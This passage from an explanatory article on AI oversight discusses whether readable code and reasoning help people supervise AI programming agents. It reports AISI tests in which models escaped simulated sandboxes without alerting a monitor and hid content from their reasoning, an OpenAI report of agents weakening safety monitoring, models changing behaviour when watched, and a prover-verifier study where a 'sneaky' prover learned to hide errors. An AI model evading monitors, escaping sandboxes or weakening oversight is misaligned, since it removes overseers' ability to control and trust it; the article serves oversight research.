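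*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news service Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), gives figures from the December report. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often models leave content out without being asked.

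In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Even with its safeguards switched off, this pre-release version refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

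Agents have also interfered with monitoring outside such tests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had in some cases treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

According to Phoenix Tech, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend toward AI systems that are harder to monitor will reverse on its own. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

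None of these experiments measured how unreadable code affects oversight. But if an agent's reasoning becomes a less reliable record of what it is doing, people will depend more on its code and actions. A team that gives up readable code now would lose that evidence as the reasoning becomes less reliable.

### Can training make answers easier to check?

Training a model for results can make its work harder to follow, so researchers have asked whether training can also make the work easier to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this at OpenAI using school maths problems. The researchers first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers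 were still right.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. These people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary.

The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round went as follows:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
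2. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", chosen at random for each problem.
3. A helpful prover earned a reward for a correct solution that convinced the verifier. A sneaky prover earned one for an incorrect solution that did so.
4. The new solutions joined the verifier's examples, and the next round began.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how convincing a solution was compared with others for the same problem. For a solution that the verifier scored 0.8 above the average, the prover received +0.8 if the answer suited its role and −0.8 if it didn't. Any solution below the average received −1, even a correct one from a helpful prover. The helpful prover therefore had to be right and show its work in a form the small verifier could check.

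Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

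The game worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the resulting provers were weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool in later rounds, and its prover was accurate but hard to follow. Poor settings may explain both failures, but the researchers also suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

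The game needs known correct answers too. When the researchers rewarded the prover only for being convincing, people got no better at judging its solutions. The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, although the trial that showed this had design flaws.

In programming, tests can partly stand in for known answers, so developers could try the same game with code. A helpful agent would write a correct change that a small model can check, while a sneaky one would hide a bug in a change that looks equally good. The hidden tests would have to be good enough to tell the two changes apart. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a compact, illegible sorting program, but they experimented only on school maths, where solutions follow fairly standard forms.

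### When is the tax worth paying?

Suppose a model trained only for results gets 5 of every 100 changes wrong, and a model trained for legibility gets 8 wrong. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of the first model's faulty changes and 70 per cent of the second's, 3.5 get through from the first and 2.4 from the second. The second model is then safer to use, although it makes more mistakes. If reviewers caught only half of its faulty changes, 4 would get through, and the first model would be safer.

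Good tests make the difference smaller. If they remove 80 per cent of the faults from both models' work before anyone reads it, 0.7 faults get through in one case and about 0.5 in the other. So requiring work that people can follow is easiest to justify for the parts of a system that tests cover badly. These figures are invented and include only mistakes. A reader may also be looking for signs that an agent exceeded its instructions, which a test of the program's output wouldn't reveal.

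It is unclear how much performance is lost when code has to be readable. In *SlopCodeBench*, GPT-5.5 passed fewer stages when the researchers told it to write tidier code, which seems to show such a loss. But Google's readable scheduling rule outperformed a less readable alternative.

Kirchner and colleagues also suggested avoiding the tax by training one model to find the answer and another to explain it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes up this idea and proposes training a solver for correctness alone, then a "translator" that turns the solver's solutions into a form that weaker systems can check.

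A translator could produce a readable version of an unreadable program. The team could then run both on the same inputs to look for differences, or release only the readable one. A translation of the agent's reasoning is harder to trust, because the translator could produce a valid argument for a change that the agent made for some other reason. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets someone check an answer, from an account of how the model reached it. A valid argument is enough to check whether a tax calculation is right, but not to learn why the agent opened a customer database.

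### The case for tests and AI reviewers

*Optimize for Human Legibility*, a short blog post, argues that managers can't guide AI programmers towards human goals if they can't evaluate what the programmers produce. It predicts that readability will become the main aim of software engineering. The post also mentions the counterargument that people can evaluate software without reading its source code, for instance by running automated tests on its behaviour.

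There is a good case for leaving most oversight to tests and models. People missed the bugs behind Anthropic's past incidents, and they can't carefully read 30,000 changes a day or tens of thousands of words of reasoning for every task. AISI notes that developers typically use one leading AI agent to monitor another. The prover-verifier experiment is also somewhat encouraging, because a small model learned to judge the work of a much larger one. On this view, insisting on readable code gives people a feeling of control, but a model that checks every command would catch more problems.

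This view is probably right about routine faults. When an agent is doing something it shouldn't, the view holds only if the reviewers are capable enough to understand the work but not so similar to the agent that they share its blind spots. Teams whose reviewers all come from one model family also have this problem of shared blind spots. The reviewers need evidence that the agent can't alter or fake, and the agent must behave the same way during a test as it does afterwards. AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are being monitored.

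A team can test some of these assumptions by planting faults. If it hides 60 acts of sabotage among ordinary changes and the reviewers find them all, then by the 3/n rule for clean test runs, the team can be fairly confident that the reviewers miss fewer than about 5 per cent of such cases. But this covers only the kinds of sabotage that somebody thought to plant. AISI's *Technical primer* warns that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

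When two AI reviewers disagree, somebody has to work out which is right, and when something goes wrong that neither predicted, somebody has to work out what happened. Asking a third model only helps if there is a reason to trust it more. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. If an agent at the online shop had copied customers' details to an outside server, the shop would need to find out what the agent did, what it had been told to do and who had approved it. Investigators could use AI to search the records, but they would still need to check its account against code and logs that a person can follow.
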